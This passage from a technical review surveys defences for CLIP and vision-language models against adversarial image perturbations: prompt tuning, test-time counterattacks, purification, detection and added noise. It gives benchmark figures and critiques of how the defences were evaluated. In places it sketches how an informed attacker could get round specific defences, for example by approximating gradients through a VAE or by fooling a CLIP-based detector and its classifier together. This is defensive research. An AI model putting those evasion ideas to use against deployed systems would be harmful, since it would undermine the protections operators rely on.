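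The effects of data and computation are harder to separate from those of the constraint to stay near CLIP's embeddings, but several results suggest that data and computation matter more. TeCoA's loss doesn't keep embeddings near CLIP's, yet TeCoA-4 is no more robust than FARE-4 on the nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet. LORE explicitly limits the drift of clean embeddings and was more robust than the FARE encoders trained alongside it. Even the alignment test is evidence against the ceiling. If one matrix can translate AdvXL's embeddings into CLIP's and the result is still robust, an encoder can be both close to CLIP and robust, at least against a weak attack at 1/255.

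The constraint may still limit robustness at larger budgets, where preserving every detail of CLIP's embeddings could conflict with ignoring perturbations. A direct test would be to train an encoder with FARE's loss on the same billions of web images, with the same network and schedule as ΔCLIP, and build a VLM on each. If FARE matched ΔCLIP's robustness, developers could have strong robustness without retraining their VLMs. None of these papers reports that experiment, and few academic groups could run it because each encoder would take a week to train on a TPU pod.

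## Adversarial prompt tuning

Adversarial prompt tuning freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains only a prompt, a few vectors added to the input of one or both encoders. The prompt can have as few as 512 trainable parameters, whereas building a robust encoder from scratch can take a week on a TPU pod. If the encoder is already robust, tuning a prompt on 16 labelled images per class can roughly double robust accuracy on a fixed classification task. Published gains are often larger with ordinary CLIP, but those gains come from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the prompt.

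### What is learned and what stays frozen

CLIP's text encoder starts by turning each word of "a photo of a dog" into a vector. CoOp, an earlier method for raising clean accuracy, replaced the words around the class name with vectors that training can set freely. *MoAPT* (2025) credits it with introducing learnable prompts to vision-language models. With M learned vectors and $c_k$ for the name of class k, the class's text embedding is

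$$w_k(V)=\psi\big([v_1,\dots,v_M,c_k]\big).$$

Adversarial prompt tuning uses TeCoA's loss but adjusts V instead of the image encoder:

$$\min_{V}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,w_y(V))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,w_k(V))/\tau}}\right].$$

A prompt of sixteen 512-number vectors has 8,192 trainable values, compared with tens of millions in the image encoder. Learning a separate prompt for each class multiplies this by the number of classes, to about 8.2 million for ImageNet.

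The learned vectors needn't correspond to words. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) trained prompts of a single vector and looked up the vocabulary entry nearest to each. The nearest entry was "wannabe" for photographs of flowers and "instyle" for pets.

Each attack step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole image encoder, so training so few values doesn't reduce computation in proportion. Most of the reduction comes from using fewer images. With 16 images for each of 37 pet breeds, 200 epochs and three attack steps, the method of Li and colleagues needs about 470,000 encoder passes, roughly a sixtieth of FARE's 28 million. The reduction is smaller on ImageNet, where each update also needs a forward and a backward pass through the text encoder for 1,000 class prompts.

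### AdvPT: a text prompt for ordinary CLIP

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, introduced AdvPT, which reduces computation further by running the attack only once.

1. Perturb each labelled training image with ten PGD steps at 8/255, pushing its embedding away from the original as measured by KL divergence.
2. Store the perturbed embeddings and set the image encoder aside.
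3. Train 32 text vectors to match each stored embedding to its class.

They tested AdvPT at 16/255 against a 40-step version of the embedding attack used in training and against RAP, which transferred images made on a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over their eight datasets.

| Encoder | Prompt | Clean | Embedding attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Hand-written | 66.8 | 13.6 | 50.3 |
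| ViT-B/16 | AdvPT | 77.0 | 37.0 | 59.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Hand-written | 73.7 | 29.9 | 61.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | AdvPT | 84.3 | 52.2 | 72.1 |

AdvPT improves accuracy under the transferred attack no more than it does on clean images, so this improvement may only show that it has fitted the prompt to the task. The gains under the embedding attack are larger, but that attack is weak. At 16/255, the undefended ViT-L/14 still averaged 29.9% accuracy and scored 50.3% on pets, whereas a strong attack should reduce an ordinary encoder's accuracy to near zero at 4/255.

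AdvPT did learn from the perturbed embeddings, since a linear classifier trained on clean embeddings had high clean accuracy but only about 4% to 14% accuracy on ViT-B/16 under the same attack. The attack probably leaves traces of the correct class in the embedding that the prompt learns to use. The perturbations were also fragile. Randomly resizing the image, without any training, restored accuracy on ViT-B/16 to 58.8%, compared with 37.0% for AdvPT, and combining the two gave 74.5%.

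AutoAttack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.0% on every dataset, while AdvPT kept between about 3% and 30%. But Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both encoders and doesn't know the prompt was tuned. Under that assumption, AutoAttack would have targeted the hand-written class sentences, and AdvPT's accuracy measures how well the resulting images transfer to a different set of text vectors.

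### APT: a text prompt for a robust encoder

Li and colleagues made two changes in their method, APT. They started with a ViT-B/32 that TeCoA had already made robust, and they computed new perturbations at every update, using three PGD steps against the current prompt. They then tested with 100 steps against the finished prompt, so the attacker knows exactly which prompt the classifier uses.

With hand-written prompts and no further training, this encoder averaged 33.0% accuracy on clean images from 11 datasets and 10.3% under attack at 4/255. The table shows what different kinds of training achieved with the encoder frozen, as clean accuracy and then robust accuracy in percent. The pixel border is a learned frame around the image, and the linear layer replaces the text encoder. (For ImageNet, "all" means 100 images per class.)

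| Labelled images per class | Pixel border | Linear layer | APT, one prompt for all classes | APT, one prompt per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| All | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

With 16 images per class, the shared prompt raises robust accuracy from 10.3% to 20.2% and clean accuracy from 33.0% to 51.1%. Li and colleagues found that, averaged across datasets, adversarial prompt tuning gave 6.9 points more robust accuracy and 3.8 points less clean accuracy than ordinary prompt tuning, which trains on clean images. So about three of the ten points gained in robustness come from fitting the prompt to the task, and about seven come from the perturbed images.

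They say one image per class is enough for a considerable improvement. This is true at a perturbation size of 1/255, where the shared prompt raised clean accuracy by 6.1 points and robust accuracy by 3.0. At 4/255, the same prompt raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.1.

The linear layer, a very simple adapter, compares well with prompts when more labels are available. With 16 images per class it is slightly more robust than either prompt, and with all the data it matches the per-class prompts in robustness but has lower clean accuracy. Prompts do better with one to four images per class, probably because the class name already gives the classifier some information about the class. The shared prompt was also more robust on unfamiliar images. After training on 16 ImageNet images per class, the linear layer had slightly higher robust accuracy than the shared prompt on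 ImageNet (12.9% against 12.3%), but lower robust accuracy on sketches of the same objects (5.1% against 8.0%).

A shared prompt also works for classes it wasn't trained on, unlike the linear layer and the per-class prompts. A one-vector prompt trained on ImageNet modestly raised average robust accuracy on ten other datasets, from 10.4% to 12.1%.

On an ordinary encoder, APT didn't work. Li and colleagues report that it either failed to improve on hand-written prompts or collapsed during training.

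### Whether an attack can undo the gain

A text prompt moves the boundaries between classes but leaves the image embedding exactly as fragile as before. Let u be the embedding of the clean image, scaled to length 1, and Δ the change that an attack makes to it. The correct class y still beats class k after the attack only if

$$\langle u,\ w_y-w_k\rangle\ >\ -\langle \Delta,\ w_y-w_k\rangle ,$$

where the text vectors also have length 1. The left side is the margin on the clean image, and the right side is how far the attack pushes the embedding towards the boundary. Changing the prompt can enlarge the margin. It can also turn the boundary so that the attack has less effect.

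APT needs a robust encoder, perhaps because tuning can then find boundaries that depend on directions in which an attacker can hardly move the embedding. For example, if an attacker can move embeddings by up to 0.3 along one axis but only 0.05 along another, a boundary across the second axis holds with a margin of 0.1, while a boundary across the first fails even with a margin of 0.2. A robust encoder leaves many directions like the second axis, but an ordinary encoder probably leaves few or none, since adversarial illusions can bring an image's embedding close to an arbitrary wrong label.

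An attacker doesn't need to know the prompt either. Once a perturbed photograph of a dog has nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a bus, any text prompt will give both the same label. The attacker can compute that perturbation from the public image encoder alone. The embedding attack in the AdvPT paper only pushed embeddings away from their original positions, so it didn't test this kind of targeted attack.

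APT's gains on a robust encoder do survive an attacker who knows the prompt. With prompts trained on all the data, Li and colleagues measured these robust accuracies at 4/255, in percent:

| Prompt in use | PGD against the prompt in use | PGD against other prompts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 10.3 | – | 8.6 |
| APT, shared | 24.8 | 35.3 to 37.9 | 19.7 |
| APT, one per class | 27.1 | 42.0 to 44.2 | 22.5 |

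The tuned prompts more than double the robust accuracy of the hand-written ones, even under AutoAttack. The third column comes from attacks on six other prompts, including random strings of letters and numbers. Keeping the learned prompt secret adds another 10 to 15 points against an attacker who has to guess it. An operator shouldn't count those points as robustness, because an attacker with similar labelled images could train a similar prompt.

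Li and colleagues also tried a version of APT that needs less computation and resembles AdvPT. It computed perturbations against the fixed sentence "a photo of a [CLASS]", so it could store and reuse the perturbed embeddings. With 16 images per class, robust accuracy was 12.3%, compared with 10.3% for hand-written prompts and 20.2% when perturbations were recomputed against the current prompt. Reusing stored perturbations lost about four fifths of the gain, even on a robust encoder. This result and APT's failure on ordinary CLIP make it unlikely that AdvPT's gains would hold against an attacker who knew the prompt, although none of these comparisons tested that directly on AdvPT.

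### Prompts and adapters that change the image encoder's output

Image-side prompts can in principle avoid the objection because they change the image embedding. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) add learned tokens to the image's patch tokens and use a trained linear projection to derive the text prompt from them. This lets the image and text prompts in their method, FAP, adapt to each other.

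Write q(x) for the class probabilities of the clean image and q(z) for those of the perturbed one. FAP's loss is

$$-\log q_y(x)+\lambda\,\big[1+\cos(\phi(x),\phi(z))\big]\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image. The KL term penalises a different answer on the perturbed image, and the inner attack searches for the perturbation that maximises it. Separating the two terms matters when there are few training images, because a prompt that can't yet classify clean images is unlikely to learn from attacked ones.

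The bracket is unusual because it lowers the loss when the image encoder gives the clean and perturbed images different embeddings. If their cosine similarity falls from 0.9 to 0, the bracket falls from 1.9 to 1, which nearly halves the penalty for the same disagreement in predictions. FARE instead trains the encoder to keep the two embeddings close. Zhou and colleagues argue that forcing them together reduces accuracy on new data, and that the text prompt can learn to give both images the same label. That may work for a classifier, but an encoder trained this way would be a poor choice for any system that uses the embedding directly.

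FAP needs 16 labelled images per class, which for ImageNet is 16,000 images, or 1.25% of the training set. Zhou and colleagues report that FAP matches the best earlier zero-shot robustness with this much data. An earlier visual prompt needed all of ImageNet and 200 learned tokens.

Other methods also tune prompts in both encoders. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that prompting only one encoder limits either robustness or clean accuracy. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) adds guidance from the original CLIP to protect clean accuracy, much as PMG-AFT does for full fine-tuning. More recent work includes *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) and *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026).

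Changing the image input is still not an easy way to make an ordinary encoder robust. Li and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a learned pixel pattern raised an ordinary ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 16.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 27.7%.

Low-rank adapters go further and change the encoders' computations at many points. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, a rank-4 adapter keeps the original 589,824 numbers frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, which have 6,144 trainable numbers in total. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) trains such adapters in both encoders from a few labelled images. Its loss is based on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that, like FAP, separates the error on clean images from the change in prediction under attack. A curriculum sets the strength of the PGD attack according to how close each perturbation is to the worst one the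 budget allows. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also trains low-rank adapters on a few labelled images.

An adapter can make the embedding itself more stable, so the objection to text prompts doesn't apply to it. But training one is a restricted form of adversarial fine-tuning, and if the loss is based on class predictions, the adapter depends on the training classes just as TeCoA does.

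### Prompts fitted to each test image

*TAPT* (2024) adjusts the prompt separately for each incoming image, because one fixed prompt can't correct every adversarial image. It needs no labels and no training on the task.

Without a label, the method needs another signal, and both TAPT and R-TPT use entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. Standard test-time prompt tuning makes several altered views of the image, such as crops, and lowers the entropy of their average prediction. With $p_i$ for the class probabilities of view i and $\bar p$ for the average over N views, that entropy splits into two parts:

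$$H(\bar p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first part measures how uncertain each view's prediction is, and the second measures how much the predictions disagree. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) minimises only the first part. Suppose one crop gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, while another, in which the attack still works, gives the reverse. The entropy of the average is 0.69, of which about 0.33 is uncertainty and 0.37 disagreement (rounded). Minimising the total entropy pushes the two predictions to agree, possibly on "cat". R-TPT avoids this pressure and handles the disagreement afterwards, by giving more weight to the views it estimates to be more reliable when it combines their predictions.

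*SS-TPT* (2026) scores the quality of each view and uses the scores both to tune the prompt and to combine the predictions, which lets it work with fewer views. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) introduces A-TPT, which uses attention to find parts of the image that the attack has left recognisable. On ImageNet and eight fine-grained datasets, A-TPT averaged 40.3% accuracy under attack with ViT-B/32, five points more than R-TPT. Its clean accuracy was 58.6%, slightly above CLIP's 57.4%. *TAME* (2026) applies a mixture of experts to the same problem.

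These gains are large for an ordinary encoder, and they probably come more from the crops than from the prompt. The prompt can't repair the embedding of the attacked image, but each crop has its own embedding, and a perturbation made for the whole image may fail on some crops. An attacker who expects the crops can use expectation over transformation to average gradients over them. Low entropy doesn't help against that attacker, because a targeted attack can make the model confidently wrong. Claims that R-TPT or its successors are robust therefore need to be tested with an attack that includes the views, the tuning and the final weighting.

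Test-time tuning also moves computation from training to inference. Each image requires an encoder pass for each view and at least one gradient computation through the text encoder.

### Whether a vision-language model benefits

A tuned text prompt does not protect LLaVA, which contains CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so the prompt has no effect on the patch tokens that reach the language model. TAPT and R-TPT also need a list of classes over which to compute entropy, and captioning has no such list. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) counts both among the defences too specialised for captioning and visual question answering.

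Tuning a prompt for the language model instead is unlikely to help if the image encoder was not adversarially trained. Malik and colleagues gained no robustness with such an encoder even when they adversarially trained the projection layer and language model, which have far more capacity than a few prompt vectors.

Image-side prompts and adapters change the patch tokens, so they could carry over to a VLM, but only if the training loss keeps those tokens stable, for example by using FARE's target. Losses based on class predictions affect the patch tokens only indirectly, and FAP's loss pushes the clean and perturbed embeddings apart.

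### When to tune a prompt

Prompt tuning suits a classification task with fixed classes when the developer has a few labelled images per class and lacks the resources to fine-tune the encoder. It also suits a service that already runs one robust encoder for many customers, because the encoder stays the same and each customer's prompt takes only a few kilobytes.

The choice of encoder matters at least as much as the prompt. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE-4 ViT-B/32 scored 48.6% on clean images and 21.9% under attack at 4/255, using hand-written prompts and no labels from the tested datasets. APT started from a much weaker TeCoA encoder and needed tuning on 16 images per class to reach 51.1% and 20.2%. The two tests used different datasets, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but it makes sense to try a better encoder before labelling images. Li and colleagues tuned prompts only on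 TeCoA encoders, so tuning could improve FARE less.

The following settings come mainly from their experiments.

- With up to four images per class, train one shared prompt of 16 vectors. At 4/255 and 16 images per class, a single vector reached 16.8% robust accuracy and 16 vectors reached 20.2%.
- With 16 or more, compare per-class prompts with an adversarially trained linear layer. Keep the shared prompt if users may add classes later.
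- Recompute the perturbations against the current prompt at every update. Three PGD steps with a step size of two thirds of the budget were enough for training.
- Start with a learning rate of 0.002 and batches of 32. Li and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with one image per class and 200 with 16.
- Test with AutoAttack against the learned prompt, then with a targeted attack that moves each embedding towards that of a photograph from another class.

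## Defences that act when the image is received

A developer can also defend a system without retraining the encoder, by processing each image when it arrives. An unmodified photograph should get nearly the same embedding, so the system should keep most of its clean accuracy. R-TPT and other methods that tune a prompt for each image have the same advantages. But every image takes more computation, and an attacker who knows about the defence can include it when computing the gradients for an attack. Few published tests used such an attacker.

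### Perturbing the image a second time

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP Is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, use the attacker's own method as a defence. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) adds a second perturbation to the incoming image, which moves its embedding away from its current position. This may move the embedding away from a wrong position chosen by an attacker, but the method does not determine the correct position.

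Contrastive spectral rectification (CSR), from Nie and colleagues, blurs the image to obtain a direction. Blurring sharply changes the embedding of an attacked image but only slightly changes that of an ordinary photograph.

1. Remove the fine detail from the image x with a low-pass filter to get $x_{\text{low}}$.
2. Compare the embeddings of x and $x_{\text{low}}$. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, pass the image on unchanged.
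3. Otherwise, take three PGD steps to find a perturbation δ, within 4/255, that maximises
$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big).$$
4. Pass on the version that scored highest.

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred image, and the second pushes it away from that of the attacked image. Both are needed, since accuracy under attack on six datasets of general objects was 69.8% with both terms, but 51.6% with the pull alone and 44.7% with the push alone.

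The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16, averaged over 16 datasets, and the time per image on one graphics card. The averages at 4/255 combine the published averages for four groups of datasets. APGD is the only part of AutoAttack used in this test. Nie and colleagues ran every method themselves, so TTC's own developers might have got better results with it.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | APGD, 4/255 | Time (ms) |
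|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| TTC | 55.0 | 24.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| R-TPT | 63.3 | 51.2 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 176.3 |
| FARE | 50.1 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 48.3 | – |
| CSR | 62.9 | 58.1 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 15.2 |

CSR's time is an average over equal numbers of clean and attacked images. A clean image takes only 4.2 ms, because step 2 usually lets it through, and an attacked one takes 26.2 ms.

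One of these high accuracies can't be a measure of robustness. An attacker can always submit the photograph unmodified, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't exceed clean accuracy. Yet CSR scores 64.4% under PGD at 4/255, which is higher than its accuracy on clean images or at 1/255. Nie and colleagues suggest that adversarial images carry information about the boundary between classes. On this explanation, the attack uses the correct label to find the direction away from it, and CSR recovers some of that information by pushing in the opposite direction. A targeted attack, which pushes images towards a chosen wrong class, reveals less about the correct label. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR kept 60.1% accuracy when APGD pushed images away from the correct text, but 45.0% under a targeted version of AutoAttack.

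FARE's row is also suspicious. FARE loses less than two points at 4/255, whereas in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* a FARE encoder of the same size fell from 50.3% to 22.4% at that budget. The most likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the adversarial images on the original CLIP and used the same images to test every defence. If so, the table shows how well each defence works against an attacker who expects plain CLIP.

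An attacker who expects CSR could add a loss term that keeps the embeddings of x and $x_{\text{low}}$ similar, so that step 2 passes the image on unchanged. This may be hard, because Nie and colleagues found that attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that others did at 2/255. They also argue mathematically that the gradient for fooling CLIP opposes the gradient for keeping the two embeddings similar. But conflicting gradients don't rule out a perturbation that achieves both aims, and Nie and colleagues report no attack that tries to find one.

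They attribute the effect of blurring to a weakness in CLIP, because about 90% of the attack gradient's energy lies outside the low frequencies. That figure may be poor evidence of a weakness. If "low" means within a radius of 40, the filter's own setting, then only 10% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image are low, and a gradient spread evenly across all frequencies would also have 90% of its energy outside them. Blurring could still work even without such a weakness, since photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies and lose little when the filter removes the rest.

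CSR changes the image rather than the classifier, so it also works in front of a VLM. Nie and colleagues attacked LLaVA at 16/255 with perturbations made on its CLIP encoder, and a language model judged the answers for 300 COCO images. CSR raised captioning accuracy from 21.3% to 64.3%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 99.2%. On Qwen2.5-VL, it raised accuracy from 18% to 57% against adversarial images made on several other encoders. CSR failed against an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image, with 3.7% accuracy on ImageNet, because a blurred image keeps its colours.

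### Rebuilding the image and taking a vote

Purification replaces the incoming image, or its embedding, with a similar one that is more typical of ordinary data. CLIPure, another 2025 method, purifies the embedding for zero-shot classification. Nie and colleagues describe purification as relying on what a diffusion model has learned.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) purify an image's pixels to defend ImageBind against adversarial illusions, which are attacks that align an image with a text of the attacker's choice. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it with some randomness, produces ten versions of the incoming image. Each version goes through the encoder and the rest of the system, and the most common answer becomes the output.

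In the main test, BindDiffusion generated a new image from each embedding and a classifier labelled it. With no attack and no defence, 42% of the labels were right. The attack reduced this to 0% and produced the attacker's label 62% of the time. With the VAE and the vote, 43% of the labels were right under attack and 46% without an attack, and none of the labels was the attacker's.

About half of the recovery under attack came from voting over ten tries. A single pass through the VAE restored only 22%, less than JPEG compression (25%) or a random shift and rotation of the image (32%). Akbarian and colleagues didn't test those simpler methods with ten tries and a vote, so the VAE may be unnecessary.

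The reported added time is under 2%, because the VAE takes 0.3 seconds and the rest of the system takes 18.3. This figure excludes the vote over ten versions, which needs ten passes through the rest of the system, or about three minutes if 18.3 seconds is the time for one pass. A plain zero-shot classifier would need ten encoder passes per image.

Akbarian and colleagues tested an attacker who computes gradients through the VAE. After 3,000 steps, the cosine similarity with the target was still below 0.19 in most attacks, while attacks on the undefended encoder generally passed 0.8 within 1,000 steps. This is better evidence than most defences of this kind have, but their explanation is worrying. They write that the VAE disrupts the flow of gradients, and a defence that only disrupts gradients often fails once the attacker approximates them. Here the attacker could run the image through the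 VAE as usual but compute gradients as if the VAE had returned its input unchanged. Averaging each step over several random reconstructions would also help the attacker.

### Detecting the attack

An operator who can refuse an attacked image doesn't need to repair it. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) use CLIP to detect attacks on other image classifiers. Their detector, A4D, compares the image with ten phrases such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels".

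1. Compute the ten cosine similarities for each of 200 clean images from the dataset in question.
2. Rescale each similarity to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and find the direction $v_1$ in which the 200 sets of ten vary most.
3. For a new image, rescale its ten similarities in the same way to get $\tilde u$. The score is $\tilde u^{\top}v_1$, and a high score suggests an attack.

Krakover and colleagues measured the detector's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one (50% for guessing). Across four classifiers, it was 96.8% to 99.8% for AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 62.8% to 86.3% for CW. They found that CW's perturbations follow the edges in the picture and so look less like noise. CW also searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which probably makes it harder to detect. The detector takes 9 ms per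 image.

A detector that scores well can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is an attack, and the detection threshold catches 95% of attacked images but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 98% of the flagged images will be clean.

The method needs no attacked images when it runs, but Krakover and colleagues used some to design it. It is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, since "An image with noise" works but "A noisy image" is useless.

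All the attacks used to test A4D targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. CLIP offers poor protection against an attacker who targets both, because the attacker can use its public weights to control the embedding and only has to keep ten similarities in their normal range. Using A4D to protect CLIP itself would be even riskier, because the classifier and detector would share an embedding, and a single perturbation of it could fool both.

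### Several encoders side by side

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, run three encoders on each image. Two are public encoders that they fine-tuned adversarially, and the third is one that they trained on clean local data. Each has its own classifier. If m is the highest class probability from one of them, its vote gets a weight proportional to

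$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}.$$

In ZePAD, a classifier that is 90% sure gets about six times the weight of one that is 50% sure. The method relies on the clean encoder being more confident on clean images and the robust encoders being more confident on attacked ones.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on small ResNet18 encoders, not on CLIP, against universal perturbations of up to 10/255 made on the public encoder. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes, ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 52.0% to 73.1% and barely changed clean accuracy (82.6% before and 82.5% after). On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy rose by 28 points. Most of that gain is probably unrelated to defence, because ZePAD trains a new encoder on house numbers, while the baseline has only a general-purpose one.

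In an ablation on photographs of animals, removing the clean encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% and robust accuracy from 74.7% to 72.5%. ZePAD runs three encoders of the same size, which takes about three times the computation of one. The operator also has to train all three first, so ZePAD keeps the original weights in a much weaker sense than CSR does. The training requires labelled data and a fixed list of classes.

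In these main tests, the attacker knows how the public encoder was trained but doesn't attack the other two. An attacker who knew about the clean encoder could make it confidently wrong. If it gave a wrong class a probability near 1 while both robust encoders gave the right class 0.6, the formula would assign the clean encoder 73% of the total weight, and the wrong class would win.

### Adding noise to LLaVA's images

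The simplest defence in this group adds random noise to each image before the encoder receives it, which takes one line of code and almost no time. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Under their ensemble of attacks, the noise raised scores from near zero to about the level of VLMs with robust encoders, and scores on clean images barely changed.

They explain this by comparing the visual features after the projection layer. The cosine similarity between an attacked image's features and those of its clean original was 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with strong noise. In angles, the gap narrowed from 58° to 45°. For their adversarially trained VLM the similarity was about 0.95, or 18°, whatever the noise, so noise had little left to correct. Attacked features also moved more than clean ones when the noise increased. (According to Nie and colleagues, Xing and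 colleagues had looked for this fragility with random noise and hadn't found it.)

The gain persisted when the attack used expectation over transformation, but Malik and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical black-box defence. The two attackers differ little, because even a fully informed attacker can't predict fresh random noise and has to average over it. Such an attacker can average over more copies and take more steps, so anyone relying on noise should increase both when testing it, until the score stops falling.

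Warning the model about adversarial images, or putting a random string or sentence before the question, did little to help ordinary LLaVA under the ensemble, perhaps because the encoder had already lost the information the question asks about. These changes helped somewhat when the encoder was robust.

### Which attackers these defences stop

These defences suit an operator whose attackers prepared their images for the public encoder and know nothing else about the system. Examples are a website that receives copies of a universal perturbation and a company that adds CSR to an internal tool without disclosing it. For these operators, CSR offers large gains in robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, and noise is worth trying first because it takes so little computation.

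These defences don't suit software that people can download, since the attacker then has the defence as well as the encoder. Secrecy is also hard to keep in a public service. The number of published defences is limited, so an attacker who can submit images repeatedly can make a version of an image to defeat each one and see which gets through. An attacker could also average gradients over several defences, as can be done over random noise.

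If attackers may study a system, its operator should use noise or purification in addition to a robust encoder, not in place of one. The operator should then measure robustness with an attack that takes the added step into account, and until then should count on no more than the encoder's own robust accuracy.

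## What robustness costs in zero-shot accuracy

Adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder less accurate on ordinary photographs, so its users lose accuracy even when nobody attacks it. In one of the most detailed measurements of this loss, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and tested its clean accuracy on 13 other datasets. The table lists their results in percent, starting with the datasets on which FARE-4 lost the most accuracy.

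| Dataset | CLIP | FARE-2 | FARE-4 | TeCoA-2 | TeCoA-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 50.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 38.0 |
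| FGVC (aircraft models) | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 87.9 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 74.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 52.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| CalTech101 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
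| **Average of the 13** | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet (used in training) | 74.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 75.2 |

FARE loses an average of 6.1 points of zero-shot accuracy when trained at 2/255 and 12.0 points at 4/255. TeCoA loses 13.1 and 18.9 points at the same budgets, so it loses more at 2/255 than FARE does at 4/255. On ImageNet, TeCoA instead gains accuracy and beats FARE, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. Developers should therefore measure the accuracy loss on datasets not used in training.

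### What the average hides

FARE-4 loses 12 points of accuracy on average, but its results on most individual datasets are far from that average. Its accuracy rises by 1.4 points on CalTech101 and falls by 44.3 points on EuroSAT, to 18.3%, which is little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. EuroSAT also accounts for nearly half of FARE-2's average loss. Over the other 12 datasets, FARE-2 loses an average of 3.3 points.

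EuroSAT scores are also unusually unstable. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which tests defences applied at inference, CLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT was 42.6%. Adding random noise to the images raised it to 53.2%, while FARE lowered it to 21.1%, even with a training budget of only 1/255. EuroSAT is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy robust encoders typically lose, but anyone who classifies satellite images should expect a large loss.

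PCAM distorts the average in another way. The original CLIP does little better than guessing between PCAM's two classes, so fine-tuning can hardly lower the clean score. FARE-4 scores about 50% with and without an attack, probably because, like LORE-4, it gives nearly every image the same label. TeCoA-4 scores 44.0% under attack at 4/255, and FARE-4's advantage on PCAM accounts for most of its lead over TeCoA-4 in average robust accuracy.

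| Datasets in the average | CLIP, clean | FARE-4, clean | TeCoA-4, clean | FARE-4, 4/255 | TeCoA-4, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 73.1 | 61.1 | 54.2 | 32.4 | 31.9 |
| Without PCAM | 74.7 | 62.1 | 54.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |
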